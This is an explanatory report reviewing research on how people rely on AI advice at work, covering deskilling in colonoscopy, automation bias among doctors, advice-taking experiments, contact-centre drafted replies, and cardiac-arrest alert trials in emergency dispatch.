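The most direct evidence of skill loss at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths on a live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

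The patients in the two periods were not the same, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. More of the later patients were men, but that can't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas. Seasonal changes or unrecorded differences between patients might explain it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies this study as the only one with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after exposure to AI.

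*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of similar software. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% once they no longer had it. After the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, there was almost no change between the first and final phases, because doctors with higher detection rates had performed a larger share of the final examinations. Experienced doctors' rates changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

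The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For both groups, the margin of error allows a fall of roughly five percentage points between the first and last phases, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work alone again. Learning with AI may also affect skill differently from adding it to an established career. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better when working alone, though they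 studied only six people.

Of the kinds of advice given during conversations, warnings are most like the colonoscopy software. A dispatcher who expects an alert for cardiac arrest might listen less closely for its signs, much as a doctor might search the screen less when software marks the growths. The colonoscopy results are a good reason to test dispatchers without their alerts. They are less relevant to drafted replies, where the skill that might be lost is choosing what to ask and say.

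### Experiments on learning with AI help

Several experiments have tested what happens when AI supplies the answer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the correct solutions. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

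In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped more of them. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the earlier problems, and help from the assistant could keep weaker people from being excluded. The second experiment gives a more reliable estimate because the researchers tested everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear.

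People who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems without help, while those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. These users chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints protects skill. Trattner summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that is consistent with this result. Unrestricted AI help in mathematics lessons harmed students' later unaided work, but an AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm.

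Other results are milder. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked out the root cause of a problem, some of them with an AI assistant, and then answered questions about the task without it. Earlier access to AI modestly helped participants with less education and didn't harm those with more. This task is closer to customer support than fraction problems are, but the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so the study didn't test whether any skill carried over to a new one. In the logic puzzles of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may partly reflect weaker solvers asking more often.

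In the fraction experiments, people who took answers directly did worse afterwards, while in the outage study, the staff who seemed to learn were those who followed suggestions most. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured correct answers and the outage study measured speed. The settings also differ in ways that could affect learning. People in the experiments had no further use for an answer they copied, and a wrong answer had no consequences. A support worker, whose pay depends partly on the result, sends the draft to a customer, has to deal with the reply, and will probably meet the same fault again that week.

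Contact-centre workers can still let an AI's drafts replace their own thinking. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that novices' gains in controlled experiments may come from "passive pasting", where people submit the AI's output unchanged. The tutors who supervised an AI and said they learned from its drafts were at least reading them, which a speaker with three open chats may not do. The experiments on fractions and puzzles are therefore more relevant to a speaker who sends drafts unread than to one who edits them and follows what happens next. None of the studies cited here tracked both kinds of speaker for years.

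### Where the assistant's next good answers come from

Skill loss among the best staff could eventually weaken the assistant too. At the software company, the vendor kept training its model on top performers' chats while they were adopting its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that staff with more than a year in the job initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% among those with less than three months, but the gap closed within five months. The most skilled staff increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

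The rise in use could mean that experienced staff were learning which suggestions to trust, or that they were settling for drafts that were only adequate.

Suppose a new batch of kettles keeps switching off, and the assistant drafts its usual advice to remove limescale. Without the assistant, a skilled speaker might have asked a few more questions and discovered a badly fitted base. If that speaker sends the draft, the transcript repeats the limescale advice, and the next version of the model has no better answer to learn from.

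The assistant also has the fewest examples to draw on when a problem is new. The tool shortened chats about the most common topics by about 10%, moderately rare ones by 14% and the rarest by 11%. The researchers suggest that staff already knew how to handle common problems, while the model had too few examples of the rarest.

The study found no sign that the model was getting worse. People who joined later, and so started with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier users. But the rollout lasted only months, which may be too short for the supply of original answers to shrink. Assistants that search company documents can also find a new refund rule without learning it from chats, and stronger models may work out some solutions themselves. Neither ability helps much when only a customer can supply the missing fact and no speaker has thought to ask for it.

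The best staff, whose conversations trained the assistant, solved no more problems per hour with it. The researchers ask whether companies should compensate staff for the conversations used in training. They had no data on individual pay, but managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical worker's take-home pay. These bonuses were usually tied to chats per hour and the share of problems solved. A bonus for speed penalizes a top performer who spends an extra twenty minutes working out a new fault.

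## Why people accept wrong advice

A bonus for speed gives a speaker one reason to send a doubtful draft, but people also accept wrong advice when they gain nothing by hurrying. Psychologists who study advice have mostly found that people listen to others too little. Experiments with AI often show that people listen to it too much. The way the advice arrives probably explains part of the difference.

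### The standard advice-taking experiment

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees someone else's answer and then gives a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed them each question again, with their own estimate and another student's, chosen at random. They could keep or change their estimate, and earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

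Researchers express the influence of the advice as a fraction, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student first guesses 1905 for the canal, sees the advice 1830 and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 years towards advice that was 75 years away:

(1885 − 1905) ÷ (1830 − 1905) = −20 ÷ −75 = 0.27

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it completely, and 0.5 means that they averaged it with their own estimate. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's guess was 36 years too late and the advice was 39 years too early. Averaging the two would have given an answer within two years of the correct date. Averaging two equally good opinions tends to beat sticking with one because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

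Yaniv's students moved an average of only 27% of the way toward their advisers' estimates (a mean weight of advice of 0.27), although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice less than half the weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this underweighting egocentric discounting. The advice still reduced the students' average error from 56 years to 45. In 22% of cases, students accepted most or all of the advice, moving roughly 70% of the way or more toward it.

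Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. Students who were more accurate initially, and so presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. In a later experiment, the computer generated some advice that pointed towards the truth and some that pointed away from it. On average, students gave less weight to the misleading advice, though nobody had told them which advice was misleading. People's existing knowledge therefore gives them some protection against bad advice, provided they think of it before they decide.

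### Advice from algorithms

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people were more likely to follow the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But the paper also cites earlier research in which people choosing books, films and jokes relied more on friends than on recommendation software, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that experts are often more resistant to algorithms than other people are.

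Resistance also grows when people watch an algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this. In one, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, each followed by the true result. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

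People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when it had just outperformed them. The same happened in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing mistakes reduced confidence in the model but barely reduced confidence in people, whose mistakes were larger.

Both findings can be true of the same person, who may readily accept an algorithm's advice until it visibly fails. But the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw the right answer after every forecast, and a speaker seldom does. A speaker will notice at once if the assistant misspells a customer's name but may never find out that it applied the wrong returns rule, so the harmless slip could reduce the speaker's trust more than the harmful error does.

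### How a live suggestion differs

A speaker often has no first estimate. If the draft appears while the speaker is still reading the customer's message, the speaker may never form an independent view of whether the refund is due. On Yaniv's account, people resist advice because they can recall reasons for their own opinion, and a speaker who has not formed an opinion has no such reasons to recall. The formula cannot be calculated without a first estimate, and it also fails when the speaker's first estimate matches the assistant's advice, because it then divides by zero.

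The advice also leaves less room for compromise. A student can choose a year between 1830 and 1905, but a refund is either due or not. If the decision is wrong, editing the apology or softening the refusal won't correct it. Rejecting a draft is also more work than rejecting a date. The student only has to type a different year, while the speaker has to find the right rule and write a new reply, so accepting the draft saves the most effort when the speaker is busiest.

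People also have little time to check advice during a live conversation. Taobao's staff took between six and eight seconds on average to decide on a suggestion, which is long enough to read two lines of text but not to open the order and the returns policy and compare them.

An unsure speaker can also tell the customer "let me check", but AI advice seems to make people less likely to do so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model they used was almost always wrong, and following its advice couldn't be explained as sensible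 delegation to a reliable tool.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The last experiment is closest to using a live assistant, because the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. In that experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it.

Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. With AI, they answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions they would have left unanswered. Confidence was also higher with AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it in the one experiment that asked about it.

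Small payments helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those who saw the advice automatically declined to answer 7% of the time rather than 1%, and were right 14% of the time rather than 7%. People without AI still did much better, answering correctly 27% of the time. The improvement suggests that some people could have resisted the advice but hadn't bothered, and a bonus based on chats per hour doesn't encourage a speaker to try.

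How much a deadline adds is less clear. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people consulted an AI that the researchers had secretly set up to give wrong answers. These people became less accurate but more confident, and neither rewards nor time pressure eliminated the effect. People evidently don't accept wrong advice only because they are rushed, but the experiments didn't measure what happens when a customer is waiting on the line.

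Film trivia is also very different from customer service, and a contact centre would soon stop using an assistant that is nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an assistant that is usually right. With such an assistant, accepting most suggestions is reasonable, and a speaker would have even less reason to examine the rare bad one.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Professionals make the same mistake in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

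| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, experience made a clear difference, but even the most experienced group rated only five or six of the 12 misleading cases correctly on average, compared with two or three for the inexperienced group. A manager who reviewed only cases with good advice would have missed this difference.

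The size of these falls is not a reliable forecast. The gap between the two columns combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The run of ten correct suggestions is more realistic, because a speaker with a good assistant will also see many sound drafts before the first bad one.

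The radiologists might have deferred to a human expert in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally in both cases. If a company replaced its AI assistant with a knowledgeable colleague who was sometimes wrong, people would probably still repeat the mistakes.

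Training people in how AI goes wrong is not enough to stop them from accepting wrong advice, as a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 shows. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

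Three assessors, who didn't know which group each doctor was in, marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. Doctors with error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

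The harm in the cases with errors was probably greater than 14 points, because that figure is an average over all six cases. If doctors' results did not suffer in the three cases without errors, the average loss in the other three was about 28 points. The 14-point average also includes doctors who never saw the errors, because consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

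These doctors had more than twelve minutes per case and nobody waiting for a reply, so haste can't have been the main reason they accepted wrong advice. They made many mistakes despite their training course. The course may have prevented others, but the trial can't show this because it included no untrained doctors.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people recognize when an assistant is wrong every time. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI adviser and answered them again.

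The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. If people had learned how reliable the AI was, those who had seen it argue for the wrong answer four times should have resisted it in the fifth conversation.

They did so only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

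| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had answered correctly and confidently | No | 38% | 48% |

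The first two rows come from separate experiments, and some of the switching in them means little, because an unsure person may change an answer for no particular reason. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The last two rows are more striking, because chance would account for only about 3% of the switching. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and the AI argued for a false answer to a question they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, nearly half of those who had talked to an adviser that was always wrong still gave up a correct answer. The difference between 48% and 38% was within the range of chance.

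People who received no feedback still rejected false claims more often than true ones in the earlier conversations, which concerned questions they felt sure about. But they did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and on the last question they trusted it as much as anyone. Even people who did reach that conclusion didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, those who had seen four wrong answers rated the adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them then followed it. A survey of how much staff trust an assistant would therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow its suggestions.

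When people were about 50% confident, the AI persuaded them of false answers almost as easily as true ones. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People who said they knew the subject well were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly more resistant. In contact centres, new staff are usually the least sure of the answer, and they also gain the most from the assistant when it is right.

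Trust also started high. The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A record of right answers added little to this trust, but visible mistakes reduced it. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants lost confidence after seeing errors.

Drafted replies are less forceful than these advisers, which had instructions to persuade and could answer objections for up to five minutes. In the experiment with 420 students, some saw only one line stating the supposed correct answer, which changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for the conversations. A draft falls between the two, since it gives reasons in fluent prose but can't answer objections. The participants also had no money at stake and consulted their adviser only five times. A speaker might learn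 more over months, but only if someone reports the errors.

### Warnings, sources and explanations

The easiest remedy is a notice saying that the AI can make mistakes, but it seems to do very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to false statements by the AI systems that organisations provide to customers, patients, students and employees. It distinguishes three things that other researchers often treat as one: whether people suspect an answer might be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured suspicion or checking directly.

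In one study, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnoses no differently from students who didn't see it. In another, criticism of AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements. A notice at the bottom of a speaker's screen has the same weakness, because it applies equally to every draft and so gives the speaker no reason to check any particular one.

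Showing the source helps more, because it makes the advice easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. For the cracked kettle, an explanation might read "this order is outside the 14-day return period", which is true and makes the wrong refusal more convincing. The rule itself, shown beside the draft, would begin "if you change your mind", and a speaker who remembers the crack could see in a second or two that it doesn't apply. A link to a forty-page policy document wouldn't help, because the speaker couldn't read it during the call.

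Specific warnings also look promising. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, who found that cues about when to doubt or trust an AI's forecasts helped people correct them in unusual cases. For the shop, such a warning might tell speakers that the assistant often treats faulty goods as unwanted ones. Someone has to discover that pattern first and update the warning when the software changes.

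Another approach is to have the speaker make a first estimate before seeing the advice. The review includes work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a suggestion, which reduced overreliance in decisions about nutrition. A contact centre could ask the speaker to choose "faulty" or "changed their mind" before the draft appears, so that the speaker has an opinion to compare with the assistant's. In a chat where the AI saves only five seconds, this extra step could take at least that long, so it makes more sense for refusals and other consequential decisions than for tracking a parcel.

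Relying less on advice is not always an improvement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people difficult reasoning and estimation problems with advice that was sometimes wrong, and tested three aids: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each aid reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Some participants became more confident after a bad decision. A speaker who rejects more of an AI's drafts overall will catch more bad ones but will also throw away good ones.

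Feedback has the best direct evidence, from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which participants learned the correct answer immediately after each conversation. A contact centre could approximate this by having reviewers check a sample of the suggestions each speaker sent and report the wrong ones the same day. Speakers would learn little about which drafts to doubt from a verdict that arrived weeks later as part of an average score.

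### Confidence signals during a call

A confidence signal, such as a percentage or a green, amber or red border, shows the speaker how likely a suggestion is to be right. In principle this is better than a general warning because it singles out the suggestions that need checking. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that when a model's explanations reflected its actual confidence, people's confidence in its answers came closer to the answers' real accuracy. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested was also a confidence signal, but it produced no general improvement in judgement.

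The people in these studies were reading at a screen and weren't talking to a customer. During a call, a speaker could take in a colour at a glance while listening. A percentage is harder to use, because the speaker has to decide whether 72% is high enough to read the draft aloud. But an amber signal is only useful if the speaker can act on it. If the relevant rule is next to the draft, a few seconds may be enough to check it. If it isn't, the speaker needs to be able to say "let me check that for you" and put the caller on hold. If a manager penalises long calls, speakers will be discouraged from doing this, and the signal will have little effect.

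An assistant that marks doubtful drafts amber and the rest green will mark some wrong drafts green. Suppose it writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 amber, including 35 of the wrong ones. A speaker who finds every error in the amber drafts and sends the green ones unread catches 35 of the 50 errors, or 70%. Someone who used to catch 20 will now catch 15 more, but a careful colleague who used to catch 40 and now trusts the colours will catch five fewer.

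Some evidence suggests that false reassurance has this effect on skilled people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of ten readers in Britain's breast-screening service, who examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts marking possible cancers. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, so the drop in everyday screening could be quite different.

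A confidence score can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In the Salesforce demonstration, the score comes from the step that detects a customer's question, so a high score may mean only that the customer very likely asked about prices. A language model that receives the 14-day rule can justifiably give high confidence to the answer that day nineteen is too late, because the arithmetic is correct. It cannot detect that the search step should have found the rule for faulty goods. The draft would probably be green, and only the speaker, who has heard the customer describe the crack, is in a position to doubt it.

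## Why people ignore correct warnings

A speaker who doubts the assistant will sometimes overrule it when it is right. The clearest example is the trial of cardiac arrest alerts on Copenhagen's emergency line. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but its warnings made no clear difference to the dispatchers' performance.

### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from a bystander's description and then explain how to give chest compressions (CPR). *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 article on medical AI, notes that every minute without CPR lowers the chance of successful resuscitation and that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes.

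Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The researchers later checked a national register to see which patients had actually had one. They excluded some calls, such as repeat calls and those where someone had already started CPR.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
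|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences between the groups in recognition, speed or CPR instructions was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw an alert took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest, while those who saw no alert took 22 seconds from the moment one would have appeared.

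If dispatchers had acted on every alert at once, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed in the first group, and they would have recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner. They would have recognised 100% of the arrests because the trial included only those the model had detected. The model missed 15% of arrests across all the calls it processed, and following its alerts couldn't have helped those patients.

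### How much the alerts could have helped

The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a 10-point rise in recognition, because in an earlier study the model had recognised about 10% more arrests than dispatchers. But dispatchers in the trial recognised 90.5% of arrests without seeing an alert. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points, which is less than the planned effect.

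Dispatchers recognised a higher share of cardiac arrests in the trial than across all emergency calls, where the figure was 77.5%. This is probably because descriptions clear enough for the model to recognise an arrest were often clear enough for a person too.

The observed gain was 2.6 points, but a standard calculation from the trial's counts shows that the true effect plausibly lies between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7. The alerts may therefore have prevented some missed arrests. A trial would need roughly 1,700 arrests in each group, about five times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size.

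The results on speed are stronger evidence that dispatchers made little use of the alerts, because a clear 20-second gain was available. The groups differed by about one second on average, with a margin of error of roughly 15 seconds, so a full 20-second gain is unlikely.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Some dispatchers may have taken an alert seriously but kept asking questions until they were sure, which would look much the same in these figures as ignoring it. The control group may also have improved because the same dispatchers saw alerts on other calls and could learn from them, which would make the alerts' effect look smaller than it was.

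### Why a good model raises so many false alarms

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. The model's figure is low largely because cardiac arrests are rare. They made up 1,110 of the 169,049 calls it processed, or about 66 in every 10,000.

The model detected 85.0% of arrests, a figure known as its *sensitivity*. In 10,000 calls, it would therefore correctly flag 56 of the 66. Its *specificity*, the share of other calls on which it correctly stayed silent, was 97.4%. It raised a false alarm on the remaining 2.6%, which sounds low, but 2.6% of the 9,934 calls without an arrest is 258 calls. The share of alerts that are right is then:

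correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 56 ÷ (56 + 258) = 17.8%

Dispatchers recognised fewer arrests but wrongly suspected one on only 0.4% of other calls. In the same 10,000 calls, they would suspect an arrest correctly about 51 times and wrongly about 40 times, so a little more than half of their suspicions would be right.

Greater sensitivity would barely improve the accuracy of the model's alerts. If the model detected all 66 arrests and raised the same number of false alarms, only about 20% of its alerts would be right. For half of its alerts to be right while it still detected 56 arrests, it would have to cut its false alarms from 258 to 56.

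Human dispatchers elsewhere have also raised many false alarms. In one study included in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a 2018 review, only 26.8% of the cardiac arrests that dispatchers suspected were real. So a rate of 17.8% is less unusual for emergency work than it might seem, though Copenhagen's staff had reason to trust their own judgement more.

### Was it reasonable to ignore the alerts?

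A dispatcher's decision matters most when the alert contradicts what they already think. In nearly two-thirds of the false alarms, the dispatcher sent the full cardiac arrest response, so obeying the alert would not have changed what they sent. Obeying it could have changed the response in the other 1,519 false alarms (both groups combined). The model also detected 54 real arrests that the dispatcher did not recognise.

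These figures suggest that when the model and the dispatcher disagreed, the model was right about once in 29 cases. The estimate is rough, because a dispatcher could fail to recognise an arrest and still send the full response for another reason. But it shows why an experienced dispatcher might learn to dismiss an alert that didn't match the caller's description.

Feedback could strengthen the habit of dismissing alerts. A false alarm may become obvious within seconds, when the caller says that the patient is sitting up and talking. A dispatcher who wrongly dismisses an alert may learn of the mistake only if someone reports back from the ambulance or hospital. As a result, dispatchers can see many of the model's false alarms without learning about most of the correct alerts they dismissed.

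Even so, patients might be better off if dispatchers always obeyed the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have added 1,519 emergency ambulance dispatches to a total of 56,449, a rise of 2.7%. Dispatchers would have sent about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, and would also have recognised about 600 other arrests sooner.

The trial did not measure how many lives this would save. If recognition during the call saved one in ten of the 54 patients, there would be about 280 extra ambulance trips for each life saved, which many health services might accept. If it saved one in fifty, there would be about 1,400. An ambulance sent to a false alarm is also unavailable to anyone else, and the protocol required a vehicle with a physician as well, so the 2.7% rise understates the burden on the ambulance service.

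So the dispatcher may be right to think that a particular alert is probably false, even though the service is right to want a response to it. A less demanding first response could ease this conflict. For example, an alert could prompt the dispatcher to ask again about the patient's breathing before sending anything. The Copenhagen trial did not test this, and asking again would use up some of the 20 seconds.

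The tool also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out. A dispatcher who saw the words that had triggered an alert could judge whether the model had misinterpreted them. But explanations can make people trust wrong advice as well as right advice, so they might not improve dispatchers' decisions. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given dispatchers more training. Training might make dispatchers respond to more alerts, but it would not make the alerts more accurate.

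### Later trials and better models

No later randomised trial has shown whether a better model, more training or a different display would make such alerts work. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found only two randomised trials, including the one in Copenhagen. Eleven of the 18 studies they reviewed developed models using past data, and none of the eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

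The second trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), tested a different kind of decision at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. When an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting, the dispatcher could ask a model which of them was at greatest risk. The model used nurses' notes from the calls, so its advice came after the conversation with the caller. In a random half of cases, the system calculated the answer but didn't show it to the dispatcher.

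In 68.3% of cases, dispatchers who saw the advice sent the first ambulance to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst. Dispatchers who didn't see it did so in 62.5% of cases, and choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The advice evidently changed many decisions, since dispatchers who saw it followed it 80.9% of the time, while those who couldn't see it chose the same patient 54.0% of the time.

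Some dispatchers seem to have asked again when the system first withheld the advice. Several differences from Copenhagen could explain why they were willing to use the advice. They had asked for help when they needed to choose, and following the advice didn't require an extra ambulance. One patient had to go first, so the advice couldn't be a false alarm in the same sense.

The improvement in patient selection is less certain than the change in dispatchers' behaviour. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned sample of 1,500 cases, and the result was of borderline statistical significance. They had to estimate some missing vital signs with a method that involves chance, and rerunning it could change whether the result was significant. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

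Dispatchers also lost some of the benefit by overruling the model. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had always followed it, they would have made the right choice in 72.2% of cases. Their actual rate was 3.9 points lower, entirely because of the 19.1% of cases in which they chose a different patient. In those cases, the model's choice must have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. But vital signs are an imperfect measure of need, and a nurse may have had a good reason to put another patient first.

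The display marked high-confidence advice in red and low-confidence advice in orange. The model was right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed its advice almost equally often in both, at 81.7% and 80.3%. Their use of the advice showed no clear change over nearly four years, so they didn't learn from experience alone when to rely on it.

Newer models may do better, but researchers have mostly tested them away from live calls. In one study that Lee and colleagues review, GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from 2024, agreed with paramedics on which ambulance request was most urgent in 76.5% of written scenarios. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested another model on past dispatch notes. Neither study can show whether a dispatcher would act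 on the advice. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than the one used in Copenhagen and could plausibly raise fewer false alarms. But few calls involve a cardiac arrest, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

### Live prompts in Seattle

Emergency services are adopting AI without waiting for more trials. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, testing or considering it. That figure covers tasks such as transcription and translation, so it doesn't show how many centres use AI to advise dispatchers during calls.

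*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti has listened to every 911 medical call in Seattle since December 2023. It prompts the dispatcher when it classifies a problem as one that a nurse line could handle. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The fire department says that transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the prompts.

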